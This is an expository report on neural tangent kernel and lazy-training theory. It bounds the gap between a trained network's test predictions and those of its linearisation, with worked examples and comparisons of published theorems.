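# How far a trained neural network's test predictions can differ from those of its linear approximation

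## The network, its linear approximation and the difference between them

An artificial neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output f(x;θ), where θ is a vector of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from randomly drawn parameters θ₀ and adjusts them step by step to bring the outputs on a set of training examples closer to known targets. The output depends on the parameters in a complicated, nonlinear way, so the result of training is hard to derive mathematically.

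One way around the difficulty is to replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters at θ₀. The expansion keeps the network's output and its slope with respect to the parameters at θ₀, and drops all curvature. Fitting this linear model under squared error has an exact solution. If the network and the linear model make nearly the same predictions after training, that solution also approximately describes the network, including on inputs outside the training set. How close the predictions are depends mostly on how far the parameters move during training and how much the slope changes as they move.

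The idea in its present form dates from 2018, when Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide (the width of a layer is its number of units). They proved that in this limit the slopes that govern training have fixed inner products, so the network's outputs evolve as those of a linear model would. Over 2018 and 2019 Simon Du, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Difan Zou and their co-authors proved that gradient descent brings the training error of wide but finite networks to zero while the parameters hardly move. Two papers of 2019 then compared the training paths of the network and the linear model directly. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did so for wide networks in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, a note from December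 2018 that they expanded the following year, argued that a suitable scaling of the output makes almost any smooth model behave like its linear approximation, so width is not really the cause. More recently Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, checked the convergence argument for two-layer networks with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

### A model with one parameter

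Take f(x;θ) = e^{θx}, which is a single unit with one weight and an exponential activation, and start at θ₀ = 0. The model then outputs 1 for every input. Let the training set contain one example, x = 1 with target 1.2. The derivative of the output with respect to θ is x·e^{θx}, which equals x at the start, so the linear approximation is

f_lin(x;θ) = 1 + xθ.

We now train each model until it fits the example. The original model fits when e^θ = 1.2, which gives θ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182. The linear one fits when 1 + θ = 1.2, which gives θ = 0.2. At the unseen input x = 2, the original predicts 1.2² = 1.44 and the linear one predicts 1.4. These predictions differ by 0.04, although both models fit the training example exactly.

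If the target is 1 + r instead of 1.2, where r is the initial error, the difference at x = 2 is (1 + r)² − (1 + 2r) = r². The difference is 0.04 for an error of 0.2 and grows to 1 for an error of 1, where the network predicts 4 and its linear approximation predicts 3.

The models' predictions also differ during training. Suppose that θ moves continuously, at a rate equal to the slope of the output times the remaining error. As θ rises, the original model's slope at x = 1 grows from 1 to 1.2, so its output reduces a given error faster than the linear model's does. At time 1 the predictions at x = 2 are 1.294 and 1.253, a difference of 0.041, which is slightly more than at the end of training. A bound meant to hold throughout training therefore has to cover earlier times as well as the end.

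### Many parameters and many examples

In general there are p parameters and n training examples (x_i, y_i). The output is a single number here; several outputs add indices and little else. Squared-error training minimises

L(θ) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i;θ))².

The residual r is the vector of the n differences y_i − f(x_i;θ) between targets and predictions. The Jacobian J(θ) is the n-by-p matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(x_i;θ), the gradient of the output on example i with respect to all the parameters. Gradient descent takes steps against the gradient of the loss. Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps, and it obeys

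dθ_t/dt = J(θ_t)ᵀ r_t.

Conventions vary between papers. For example, Zhu gives the residual the opposite sign, and *Deep Learning: A Statistical Viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) divides the loss by n, which only changes the unit of time.

The chain rule turns this equation for the parameters into one for the predictions. At any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set,

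df(x;θ_t)/dt = Σ_i K_t(x,x_i) r_{t,i}, where K_t(x,x') = ∇f(x;θ_t)·∇f(x';θ_t).

The function K_t, called the tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x' changes the prediction at x. To first order, the step has no effect if the gradients at x and x' are orthogonal and a large effect if they point the same way. In the one-parameter model, K₀(1,1) = 1 and K₀(2,1) = 2, so at the start the prediction at x = 2 moves twice as fast as the prediction at x = 1, even though only x = 1 has a target.

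On the training inputs, the kernel values form an n-by-n matrix K_t = J(θ_t)J(θ_t)ᵀ, and the residual obeys dr_t/dt = −K_t r_t. This equation is nonlinear because K_t depends on the parameters and changes as they move (in the one-parameter model it rises from 1 to 1.44), so there is usually no formula for the trained network. The eigenvalues of K₀ are the squares of the singular values of the initial Jacobian. The smallest and largest of these singular values, σ_min and σ_max, determine the slowest and fastest rates at which training errors initially shrink.

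### The linearised model and its exact solution

The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion

f_lin(x;θ) = f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearised model is linear in θ. As Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, it is generally not linear in x, because both f(x;θ₀) and the gradient at θ₀ can be complicated functions of the input. (The exponential example happens to give a straight line in x as well.) One can think of the model as ordinary linear regression where the features of x are the p entries of ∇f(x;θ₀). These features come from the random starting point, and training never changes them.

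Let θ̄_t denote the parameters of the linearised model when it follows its own gradient flow from the same start θ₀. Its Jacobian stays at J₀ = J(θ₀) and its kernel at K₀, so its residual r̄_t obeys a linear equation with constant coefficients:

r̄_t = e^{−K₀t} r₀.

Each eigenvector of K₀ is a pattern of errors across the training set. The part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^{−λt}, so patterns with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. Jacot and colleagues took this as a theoretical motivation for stopping training early, before the model fits the patterns with small eigenvalues, which may be mostly noise.

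Putting r̄_t into the equation for the parameters and integrating over time gives

θ̄_t − θ₀ = J₀ᵀ K₀⁻¹ (I − e^{−K₀t}) r₀,

and, after taking the inner product with ∇f(x;θ₀),

f_lin(x;θ̄_t) = f(x;θ₀) + k₀(x)ᵀ K₀⁻¹ (I − e^{−K₀t}) r₀.

Here k₀(x) is the vector of the n kernel values K₀(x,x_i) between the test input and the training inputs. Lee and colleagues state these formulas with a learning rate that multiplies the time. They assume that K₀ is invertible, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. The prediction at any x and any time can then be computed from outputs and gradients at initialisation, without training. For the one-parameter model, with K₀ = 1, k₀(2) = 2 and r₀ = 0.2, the formula gives 1 + 0.4(1 − e^{−t}), which is 1.253 at time 1 and tends to 1.4, as before.

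For gradient descent with a finite step size η, the factor (I − ηK₀)^i replaces e^{−K₀t} after i steps. As training time goes to infinity, the exponential goes to zero and the linearised model fits every training target. Infinitely many parameter vectors usually fit the targets, but gradient flow converges to the one closest to θ₀, as Bartlett and colleagues note. The linearised model therefore has a definite prediction at every test input, even when the data alone don't determine its parameters.

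The closed form holds only for squared error. For other losses, the linearised model still has constant gradients, but its residual no longer follows a linear equation. One can also train the linearised model directly, with mini-batches and the other usual tools, as Lee and colleagues did in some experiments.

### Three comparisons

There are three different ways to compare a trained network with a linear model, and they are easy to mix up.

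The Taylor remainder is f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ_t). Both terms use the network's trained parameters θ_t, and the linearised model is not trained. The remainder therefore shows whether the Taylor expansion is still accurate at those parameters. In the one-parameter model at x = 2, the remainder is 1.44 − 1.365, or about 0.075.

The prediction gap is the size of f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t), where each model has the parameters from its own training. This report is about the gap because it determines whether one could have trained the linearised model instead. Neither the gap nor the remainder bounds the other. At x = 2 the gap is 0.04, about half the remainder, but at x = −1 the gap is 0.033 and the remainder is 0.016.

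Notation can obscure the distinction. Lee and colleagues define their linearised model with the symbol θ_t, which also stands for the network's parameters, but their next equation gives the linearised model its own dynamics, so their results concern the prediction gap. Chizat and colleagues use separate symbols for the two paths. They define lazy training, also called the linear regime, as the situation in which the paths stay close until training stops. The paths start out close because the two models have the same outputs and gradients at time zero, so their predictions initially change at the same rate and in the same direction.

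A third comparison is between the network and the infinite-width kernel predictor, which replaces K₀ in the formulas above with the limiting kernel of an infinitely wide network. Jacot and colleagues showed that this limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, so the predictor does not use the gradients of the particular network. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) uses the limiting kernel to study how wide networks generalise.

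The infinite-width comparison has an extra source of error because a finite network's initial kernel differs by chance from the limiting kernel. Lee and colleagues found that for finite networks the initial kernel predicts training better than the limiting one. They attribute this to the kernel's change during training shrinking roughly in proportion to one over the width, while its initial distance from the limit shrinks only as one over the square root of the width. A network can therefore be very close to its own linearised model but noticeably further from the infinite-width predictor. Plenk and colleagues distinguish all three comparisons and bound the first two separately, so their paper is a convenient guide to the terminology.

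The prediction gap is also not directly related to the generalisation gap, which is a model's test error minus its average error on the training set. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) defines the test error as the expected squared error on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Measuring the generalisation gap therefore requires true labels, whereas the prediction gap compares the outputs of two models without using labels.

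In the one-parameter model, both fits have zero training error, and their predictions at x = 2 differ by 0.04. If the true relation is 1.2^x, the original model is exactly right at x = 2 and the linearised one has a squared error of 0.0016. The reverse holds if the true relation is 1 + 0.2x. The prediction gap therefore doesn't determine which model is more accurate, or whether either is accurate, since two models can agree everywhere and both be badly wrong.

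### The basic inequality

To bound the prediction gap, add and subtract f_lin(x;θ_t), the linearised model at the network's parameters:

f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t) = [f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ_t)] + [f_lin(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t)].

The first bracket is the Taylor remainder. Write Δ = θ_t − θ₀ and walk along the straight line from θ₀ to θ_t. The remainder is the integral, for s from 0 to 1, of

(∇f(x;θ₀ + sΔ) − ∇f(x;θ₀))·Δ.

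Suppose that along this line the gradient changes by at most L(x) per unit of parameter movement. After a fraction s of the way it has changed by at most L(x)·s·‖Δ‖, so the integrand is at most L(x)·s·‖Δ‖². Integrating s from 0 to 1 gives the factor ½. The second bracket is simpler, because the linearised model is linear: it equals ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ_t − θ̄_t), which is at most the product of the two lengths. Together,

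|f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t)| ≤ ½ · L(x) · ‖θ_t − θ₀‖² + ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖ · ‖θ_t − θ̄_t‖.

The gradient Lipschitz constant at x, L(x), measures how quickly the output's gradient with respect to the parameters can change as the parameters move. It is zero for a model that is linear in its parameters. The parameter drift, ‖θ_t − θ₀‖, is the distance between the network's current and initial parameters. It is squared because a longer move both changes the gradient more and applies that change over a greater distance. The factor ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖ measures how sensitive the initial prediction at x is to the parameters. The last factor, the path separation, is the distance between the two models' parameters at the same time in training.

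Plenk and colleagues apply this two-term split to each input separately, and Bartlett and colleagues apply it to the root-mean-square gap over random test inputs. Both integrate the remainder along the curved training path instead of the straight line. In Bartlett and colleagues' version, the length of that path replaces one of the two factors of drift, and the ½ disappears. Misiakiewicz and Montanari integrate along the straight line, for the training outputs, but also state the result without the ½. These differences have little effect on how the bounds scale.

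The inequality can be loose, even for the one-parameter model. At x = 2, the gradient Lipschitz constant along the line is 5.76, the drift is 0.182, the initial gradient is 2 and the path separation is 0.018. The bound is then about 0.096 + 0.035 = 0.131, more than three times the actual gap of 0.04. Part of the excess comes from using the largest curvature along the whole line. The rest arises because the two brackets have opposite signs (+0.075 and −0.035) and partly cancel, while the inequality adds their sizes. At a training input that both models fit exactly, the brackets must cancel completely. Some of this cancellation probably carries over to test inputs that resemble the training data, but every bound that starts from the inequality ignores it.

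All distances here are Euclidean, and the choice of norm matters. Zhu calculated that if parameter movement is measured by the largest change in any single parameter, the second derivative of a two-layer network grows as the square root of the width, and the Taylor argument can no longer give the expected error of order one over the square root of the width. The activation function must also be smooth. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, has a kink at zero where the gradient can jump, so L(x) need not be finite and the first term needs another argument.

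Only two of the four factors, L(x) and ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖, depend on the test input, and one can study them before training begins. The other two, the drift and the path separation, result from training on the n examples. The drift depends on the size of the initial residual and how easily parameter changes can correct it. The paths separate because training uses the current Jacobian J(θ_t) for the network but keeps using J₀ for the linearised model. The further the parameters drift, the more the Jacobian can change and push the paths apart. A usable bound on the prediction gap has to control both distances using quantities known at initialisation, chiefly the residual and the singular values of the Jacobian.

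## A general bound for well-conditioned problems

For squared error, Theorem 5.1 of *Deep Learning*, the survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, bounds both the drift and the path separation for any model whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. The theorem uses limits on that rate, the initial residual r₀, and the singular values σ_min and σ_max. It does not involve layers, width or random initialisation.

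### The condition and the four conclusions

Write f_n(θ) for the vector of the n training outputs, so that its derivative Df_n(θ) is the Jacobian J(θ). Let L_n, short for Lip(Df_n), be the smallest number for which

‖J(θ) − J(θ')‖ ≤ L_n ‖θ − θ'‖

for all pairs of parameter vectors. The norm of a matrix here is its largest singular value. The theorem assumes that

L_n ‖r₀‖ < σ_min²/4.

A linear model can remove the residual r₀ by moving its parameters a distance of at most ‖r₀‖/σ_min. The network's Jacobian can change by up to L_n‖r₀‖/σ_min over that distance. The condition keeps this change below σ_min/4, so the network can still correct every pattern of training errors as its parameters move.

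The factor ¼ is close to the best possible, as an example with a single training output f(θ) = σθ − ½Lθ² shows. Its slope is σ at the starting point θ = 0 and decreases at rate L, so its maximum is σ²/(2L). No parameter value can then fit a target r₀ with Lr₀ > σ²/2, so no theorem of this form could replace ¼ with a number above ½.

Under the condition, four bounds hold at every time t ≥ 0:

- Training loss: L(θ_t) ≤ L(θ₀) e^{−σ_min² t/2}
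- Drift: ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2‖r₀‖/σ_min
- Path separation: ‖θ_t − θ̄_t‖ ≤ 180 L_n σ_max² ‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵
- Test predictions: (E_x |f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t)|²)^{1/2} ≤ [4 Lip(Df)/σ_min² + 180 ‖Df(θ₀)‖ L_n σ_max²/σ_min⁵] ‖r₀‖²

In the last line, E_x is the average over random test inputs from a distribution P. The number ‖Df(θ₀)‖ is the largest root-mean-square change in the predictions on such inputs per unit of parameter movement, to first order at θ₀. Lip(Df) is the corresponding Lipschitz constant, with the average over P in place of the sum over training examples. (In the survey's units of time, the decay rate is σ_min²/(2n).)

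The loss and drift bounds follow from a result in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018). Bartlett and colleagues prove the other two bounds in an appendix.

### Why the parameters stay close to their starting point

Suppose for now that the smallest singular value of J(θ_t) never falls below σ_min/2. The residual obeys dr_t/dt = −J(θ_t)J(θ_t)ᵀr_t, so its length changes at the rate

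d‖r_t‖/dt = −‖J(θ_t)ᵀr_t‖² / ‖r_t‖.

By assumption ‖J(θ_t)ᵀr_t‖ ≥ (σ_min/2)‖r_t‖. Applying this to one of the two factors in the numerator gives

d‖r_t‖/dt ≤ −(σ_min/2) ‖J(θ_t)ᵀr_t‖.

But J(θ_t)ᵀr_t is the velocity of the parameters. Every unit of distance that the parameters travel therefore reduces the residual by at least σ_min/2. Integrating from time 0 to t,

‖r_t‖ + (σ_min/2) · (length of the path up to time t) ≤ ‖r₀‖.

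The residual's length cannot be negative, so the path is no longer than 2‖r₀‖/σ_min. The drift is the straight-line distance between the ends of the path, so the same bound applies to it.

Applying the assumption to both factors instead gives d‖r_t‖/dt ≤ −(σ_min²/4)‖r_t‖. The residual then decays at least as fast as e^{−σ_min² t/4}, and squaring gives the bound on the loss.

Integrating the speed over this exponential decay also bounds the drift. The speed is at most (3/2)σ_max‖r_t‖, so the drift is at most 6σ_max‖r₀‖/σ_min², which is worse by a factor of 3σ_max/σ_min. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi avoid this extra factor by tracking the weighted sum of residual and distance, as above.

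The drift is small if the Jacobian stays well-conditioned, which in turn holds if the drift is small. A first-exit argument keeps the proof from being circular.

Within the ball of radius ρ = σ_min/(2L_n) around θ₀, the Jacobian differs from J₀ by at most L_nρ = σ_min/2. No singular value can change by more than the norm of the change in the matrix, so the smallest one remains at least σ_min/2 throughout the ball.

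Now suppose that the parameters leave the ball at some point. They start at its centre and move continuously, so there is a first time T at which their distance from θ₀ equals ρ. Up to time T they were inside the ball, the assumption about the Jacobian held, and the drift bound applies. At time T the distance is therefore at most 2‖r₀‖/σ_min. The theorem's condition, rearranged, is

2‖r₀‖/σ_min < σ_min/(2L_n) = ρ.

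The distance at time T would have to be both equal to ρ and smaller than ρ, which is impossible. So the parameters never leave the ball, and the assumption holds at all times. The argument is not circular because the drift bound at time T uses the Jacobian only along the path up to T, where we already know it is well-conditioned.

Since the path has finite length, the parameters converge to a definite endpoint, and the training error there is zero.

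The proof uses the Lipschitz constant only within a distance 2‖r₀‖/σ_min of θ₀. The bound can therefore apply to models such as the exponential model e^{θx}, whose Lipschitz constant over all θ is infinite. With the training example x = 1 and an initial error of 0.2, L_n over the relevant range |θ| ≤ 0.4 is e^{0.4} ≈ 1.49. The product L_n‖r₀‖ is then 0.30, above the limit of 0.25. Training still converges, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An initial error of 0.1 would satisfy it.

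The drift bound cannot be improved by much. Fitting the data requires the training outputs to change by r₀. If the Jacobian's norm is at most β in the region, moving the parameters a distance d changes the outputs by at most βd, so every exact fit there lies at least ‖r₀‖/β from θ₀. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use this lower bound to show that gradient descent ends nearly as close to θ₀ as any exact fit, up to a factor of the ratio of the Jacobian's largest to smallest singular value. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, stays within a distance of the same order with high probability.

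### How far the two training paths separate

To bound the path separation, first compare the two models on the training inputs. Let e_t be the vector of differences between the network's training outputs at time t and those of the linearised model. It starts at zero and obeys

de_t/dt = −K_t e_t + (K_t − K₀) r̄_t,

where r̄_t is the residual of the linearised model. The term −K_t e_t shrinks existing differences, while (K_t − K₀) r̄_t creates new ones for as long as the kernel differs from its initial value and the linearised model still has errors to correct.

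Since K = JJᵀ, a change of size δ in the Jacobian changes the kernel by at most 2σ_max δ + δ². Here δ is at most L_n times the drift and never exceeds σ_min/2, so

‖K_t − K₀‖ ≤ (5/2) σ_max L_n · 2‖r₀‖/σ_min = 5 σ_max L_n ‖r₀‖/σ_min.

The linearised residual decays at least as fast as e^{−σ_min² t}, so the integral of its length over all time is at most ‖r₀‖/σ_min². A new difference in outputs shrinks at a rate of at least σ_min²/4, so it adds at most 4/σ_min² times its initial size to the integral of ‖e_t‖. Multiplying these three bounds gives

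∫ ‖e_t‖ dt ≤ 20 σ_max L_n ‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵.

The parameters separate at the velocity

d(θ_t − θ̄_t)/dt = (J(θ_t) − J₀)ᵀ r_t − J₀ᵀ e_t.

The integral of the last term is at most σ_max times the integral of ‖e_t‖, or 20 L_nσ_max²‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵. The other term contributes at most 8 L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min³. Because σ_max ≥ σ_min, the sum is at most

28 L_n σ_max² ‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵.

This has the same form as the theorem's bound, with 28 in place of 180, so the published constant is larger than necessary. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) uses a similar argument for networks with one hidden layer. It starts from exponential decay of both residuals and integrates a system of differential inequalities.

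In the derivation, one of the five powers of σ_min comes from the drift, two from the time the linearised model needs to fit the data, and two from the time differences in the outputs take to disappear. The two powers of σ_max come from converting a change in the Jacobian into a change in the kernel and converting differences in outputs back into parameter movement.

Bartlett and colleagues also give an alternative bound on the path separation, 32σ_max‖r₀‖/σ_min² + 16L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min³, and use the smaller of the two. The network's parameters stay within 2‖r₀‖/σ_min of θ₀ and the linearised model's stay within ‖r₀‖/σ_min, so they are never more than 3‖r₀‖/σ_min apart. This simpler bound is always smaller than the alternative.

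### From the parameters to test predictions

The test bound follows from the basic inequality in the previous section, with root-mean-square averages over test inputs in place of absolute values at one input. The Taylor remainder is at most Lip(Df) times the squared drift, and so at most 4 Lip(Df)‖r₀‖²/σ_min². The straight-line argument would halve this bound. The other term is ‖Df(θ₀)‖ times the path separation.

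L_n appears in the bound because the training path depends on the network's outputs and gradients at the training inputs. Lip(Df) is needed as well because the gradient at a test input can change much faster than the gradients at the training inputs. For example, consider

f(x;θ) = 1 + xθ + c(x − 1)θ²,

trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1.2. At x = 1 the last term vanishes, so the training output is exactly linear in θ. L_n is zero, both models follow the same path, and both end at θ = 0.2. At x = 2, however, the network predicts 1.4 + 0.04c and the linearised model predicts 1.4. With c = 100 the gap is 4, and no measurement on the training set would reveal it.

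The bound on the test predictions also holds only on average. A small root-mean-square gap limits how often large gaps occur, but not how large they can be. If the root-mean-square gap is 0.036, the gap can exceed 0.36 on at most 1% of inputs, but it could still be as large as 3.6 on one input in ten thousand. Inputs that never occur under P have no effect on the average.

The basic inequality also gives a bound for a particular input x, using L(x) and ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖. The bounds on drift and separation stay the same, but the result can be much larger than the average bound. Suppose N equally likely test inputs have orthogonal initial gradients, all of length G. To first order, moving the parameters a unit distance in any direction then changes the predictions by at most G/√N in root mean square, whereas the prediction at a single input can change by G. The average bound is smaller because one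 parameter movement cannot strongly affect all these predictions at once.

The proof does not require the training data to come from P, so the theorem also applies to a shifted test distribution if ‖Df(θ₀)‖ and Lip(Df) are computed for that distribution.

### A numerical example

Consider a problem with n = 100 training examples, ‖r₀‖ = 5, σ_min = 10, σ_max = 20, L_n = 0.1, Lip(Df) = 0.01 and ‖Df(θ₀)‖ = 2. The test quantities Lip(Df) and ‖Df(θ₀)‖ are a tenth of their training counterparts, L_n and σ_max, because the test quantities are averages, while the training Jacobian sums squared changes over 100 examples.

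The condition holds easily, since L_n‖r₀‖ is 0.5 and the limit is 25. The drift is at most 2 × 5/10 = 1. Exact fits within this distance lie at least about 0.25 from the start, so the drift bound is at most four times too large. The two terms of the test bound are

4 × 0.01/100 × 25 = 0.01 for the Taylor remainder, and

180 × 2 × 0.1 × 400/100,000 × 25 = 3.6 for the path separation.

The root-mean-square residual at initialisation is 5/√100 = 0.5, which is also the total correction that training makes to the training outputs. The bound of 3.61 on the difference between the two models is about seven times as large, so it is uninformative. The theorem's bound of 1.8 on the path separation is also looser than the simpler bound 3‖r₀‖/σ_min, which gives 1.5.

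If both Lipschitz constants are 100 times smaller, the bound falls to about 0.036, or 7% of the initial root-mean-square residual. Wider networks can have constants this small, and a later section derives how fast the constants shrink with width for two-layer networks. The table shows how this change and changes in σ_min affect the bound, with everything else fixed.

| Change to the example | Taylor term | Separation term | Total |
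|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.61 |
| Both Lipschitz constants 100 times smaller | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| σ_min = 5 | 0.04 | 115.2 | 115.24 |
| σ_min = 20 | 0.0025 | 0.1125 | 0.115 |

The separation term dominates in every row. Halving σ_min multiplies the separation term by 32 but the Taylor term by only 4. The convergence condition still holds at σ_min = 5, where the limit is 6.25. A problem can therefore satisfy the theorem's assumption by a wide margin and still have a useless bound on the prediction gap.

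Much of the excess in the original example comes from the theorem's constants. Since the drift is at most 1, the Jacobian changes by at most 0.1, so its smallest singular value never falls below 9.9. The theorem's proof uses a lower bound of only 5. Repeating the proof with 9.9 bounds the drift by 0.51 and lowers the bound on the path separation from 1.8 to about 0.023. The test bound becomes about 0.048, roughly a tenth of the initial root-mean-square residual. In general, when the condition holds by a wide margin, a constant of about 3 can replace the 180. For a real model, it is therefore better to redo the proof with measured values than to use the published formula. This improves the constants, but the bound still depends on the fifth power of σ_min.

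### When the smallest singular value is tiny

The dependence on σ_min is a serious limitation because σ_min describes only the training pattern that the model fits most slowly. Suppose two training inputs are nearly identical and their gradients differ by a small vector ε. Moving the parameters then barely changes the difference between the two outputs, and σ_min is at most ‖ε‖/√2. If the two targets are also nearly identical, there is almost no error in this difference to correct, so the slow fitting hardly matters. The theorem's bound still grows without limit as ε shrinks, because it treats the whole residual as if it decayed at the slowest rate.

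Adding training data loosens the bound in three ways. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that extra examples can only raise the largest singular value and lower the smallest, while the initial residual typically grows as √n.

Small singular values are also common in practice. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Overparameterization without Overfitting*, found that the Jacobians of typical deep networks have a few large singular values and many small ones. In their experiments, the labels lay mostly along the directions with large singular values, where training is fast, while label noise fell largely on the slower directions. Their theory splits the spectrum at a chosen cutoff, so it can describe a network that stops training before fitting the slow directions, without relying on σ_min.

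That option isn't available for Theorem 5.1, which covers training all the way to zero error. The parameters keep moving until the last error is gone, so some guarantee about the slowest direction is hard to avoid. Bounds for a limited training time don't have to depend on σ_min, as the next section explains.

### Gradient descent with finite steps

Theorem 5.1 concerns gradient flow, but computers train in finite steps. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives a discrete version as Theorem 11.14, adapting a proof by Lee and colleagues for wide networks. Theorem 11.14 also bounds the gap at every input of limited size instead of on average.

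Their assumptions concern all inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ R, including the training inputs, and all parameters within a distance ρ of θ₀. For these, the gradient ∇f(x;θ) has length at most U and Lipschitz constant at most M. The radius and the required smoothness are

ρ = 2√n U‖r₀‖/σ_min² and M ≤ σ_min⁴/(12 n^{3/2} U² ‖r₀‖).

The step size η must be below 1/(σ_min² + σ_max²), for a squared-error loss without the factor ½. Then, after any number of steps k and for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ R,

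|f(x;θ_k) − f_lin(x;θ̄_k)| ≤ (4√n U M ρ ‖r₀‖/σ_min²) · (1 + nU²/(η² σ_min⁴ (σ_min² + σ_max²))).

The first-exit argument relied on continuous motion, but a finite step could jump across the edge of the ball, so Petersen and Zech use induction instead. Suppose the parameters have stayed in the ball for k steps and the residual has shrunk by at least the factor 1 − ησ_min² at each one. The next step has length at most 2η√n U‖r₀‖(1 − ησ_min²)^k. Over all k, these bounds form a geometric series that sums to exactly ρ, so the next step also ends in the ball. There, the matrix that governs the update differs from K₀ by at most 3nUMρ, which the condition on M keeps below σ_min²/2. The residual therefore shrinks by at least the same factor again, which completes the induction step.

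They then get the prediction gap by subtracting the two models' update rules, first on the training inputs and then at x, and adding up the differences over all steps. These sums are the discrete counterparts of the integrals above.

The factor 1/η² in the result is odd, because it makes the bound grow without limit as the steps shrink and gradient descent approaches gradient flow. It is an artifact of the proof, which at one point replaces η by its upper limit, so the remaining powers of η no longer cancel. Keeping η throughout changes the second bracket to 1 + 2nU²/σ_min², which does not depend on the step size.

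Petersen and Zech require smoothness only in a ball, whereas Bartlett and colleagues state their condition with a Lipschitz constant over all parameters, although their proof doesn't need it to hold everywhere. But Petersen and Zech need a single gradient bound U that holds for every allowed input, and they use √n U where Bartlett and colleagues use σ_max. √n U is never smaller than σ_max, and it is much larger when the training gradients point in many different directions.

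The difference is large in the numerical example. The squares of the 100 singular values add up to at least 10,000, so at least one training gradient has length 10 or more, and U must be at least 10. √n U is therefore at least 100, while σ_max is 20. If the Jacobian changes at its full rate near θ₀, L_n = 0.1 requires M to be at least 0.01. Petersen and Zech's condition allows M to be at most 0.0017, so their theorem does not apply, although the survey's condition holds by a factor of 50.

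If the Lipschitz constants are 100 times smaller, their condition can hold, but their bound is about 10 at each input even with the smallest possible U and M and the largest allowed step size. The average bound from Theorem 5.1 is 0.036. Removing the spurious dependence on η reduces their bound to about 4, which is still eight times the initial root-mean-square residual.

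## Scaling up a model's output, and how long the approximation lasts

The bounds in the previous section are small when a model's gradients are large compared with the rate at which they change. Chizat and colleagues make this true of almost any smooth model by multiplying its output by a large number α. A small change in the parameters then changes the output a lot, so the model can fit the data before its gradients have changed much. Their bounds for a limited training time don't involve σ_min, but they grow with that time.

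### What the scale factor does

Let h(θ) be the vector of the n training outputs before scaling, J(θ) its Jacobian and y the vector of targets. The scaled model αh has residual r_t = y − αh(θ_t). Chizat and colleagues also divide the loss by α², so training minimises ‖y − αh(θ)‖²/(2α²). Gradient flow then gives

dθ_t/dt = (1/α) J(θ_t)ᵀ r_t and dr_t/dt = −J(θ_t)J(θ_t)ᵀ r_t.

The parameters move at a speed proportional to 1/α, but α cancels from the equation for the residual, so the model learns about as fast as before while its parameters move much less. Without the division by α², the flow would follow the same path α² times faster, and gradient descent would need steps α² times smaller to stay stable. The training time T in these units is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps.

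To see the effect more clearly, let φ = α(θ − θ₀). As a function of φ, the scaled model has the same Jacobian as h, but the Jacobian changes α times more slowly, because moving φ by one unit moves θ by 1/α. The ordinary gradient flow for φ is the flow above. Scaling therefore amounts to keeping the gradients and dividing every gradient Lipschitz constant by α. In the numerical example of the previous section, α = 100 lowers the bound on the test predictions from 3.61 to 0.036 if the initial output is zero.

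The one-parameter model shows the same effect. Its scaled version is α(e^{θx} − 1), whose output starts at zero. Trained on x = 1 with target r, it fits when e^θ = 1 + r/α, and at x = 2 it then predicts 2r + r²/α. The linearised model predicts 2r, so the gap is r²/α, compared with r² without scaling.

Subtracting the 1 is essential because the model αe^{θx} starts with the output α, so its initial error grows with α. For α = 10 and a target of 1.2, the trained network predicts 0.144 at x = 2, while the linearised model predicts −7.6. Chizat and colleagues avoid this by either subtracting the initial output, which leaves the gradients unchanged, or pairing each hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so that the two cancel at the start.

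### A criterion from one gradient step

Chizat and colleagues derive a simple test for the linear regime from a single step θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇F(θ₀) on the loss F(θ) = ½‖h(θ) − y‖². To first order, the step reduces the loss by the fraction

η‖∇F(θ₀)‖²/F(θ₀).

The parameters move a distance η‖∇F(θ₀)‖, so the Jacobian Dh changes by at most that distance times the norm of the second derivative D²h. As a fraction of its size, the Jacobian changes by at most

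η‖∇F(θ₀)‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖/‖Dh(θ₀)‖.

The linear approximation should work if the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the Jacobian changes, which requires

‖∇F(θ₀)‖/F(θ₀) ≫ ‖D²h(θ₀)‖/‖Dh(θ₀)‖.

For squared error, the gradient is Dh(θ₀)ᵀ(h(θ₀) − y). Chizat and colleagues approximate its length by ‖Dh(θ₀)‖·‖h(θ₀) − y‖. Substituting this and dropping a factor of 2 gives

‖h(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖/‖Dh(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1.

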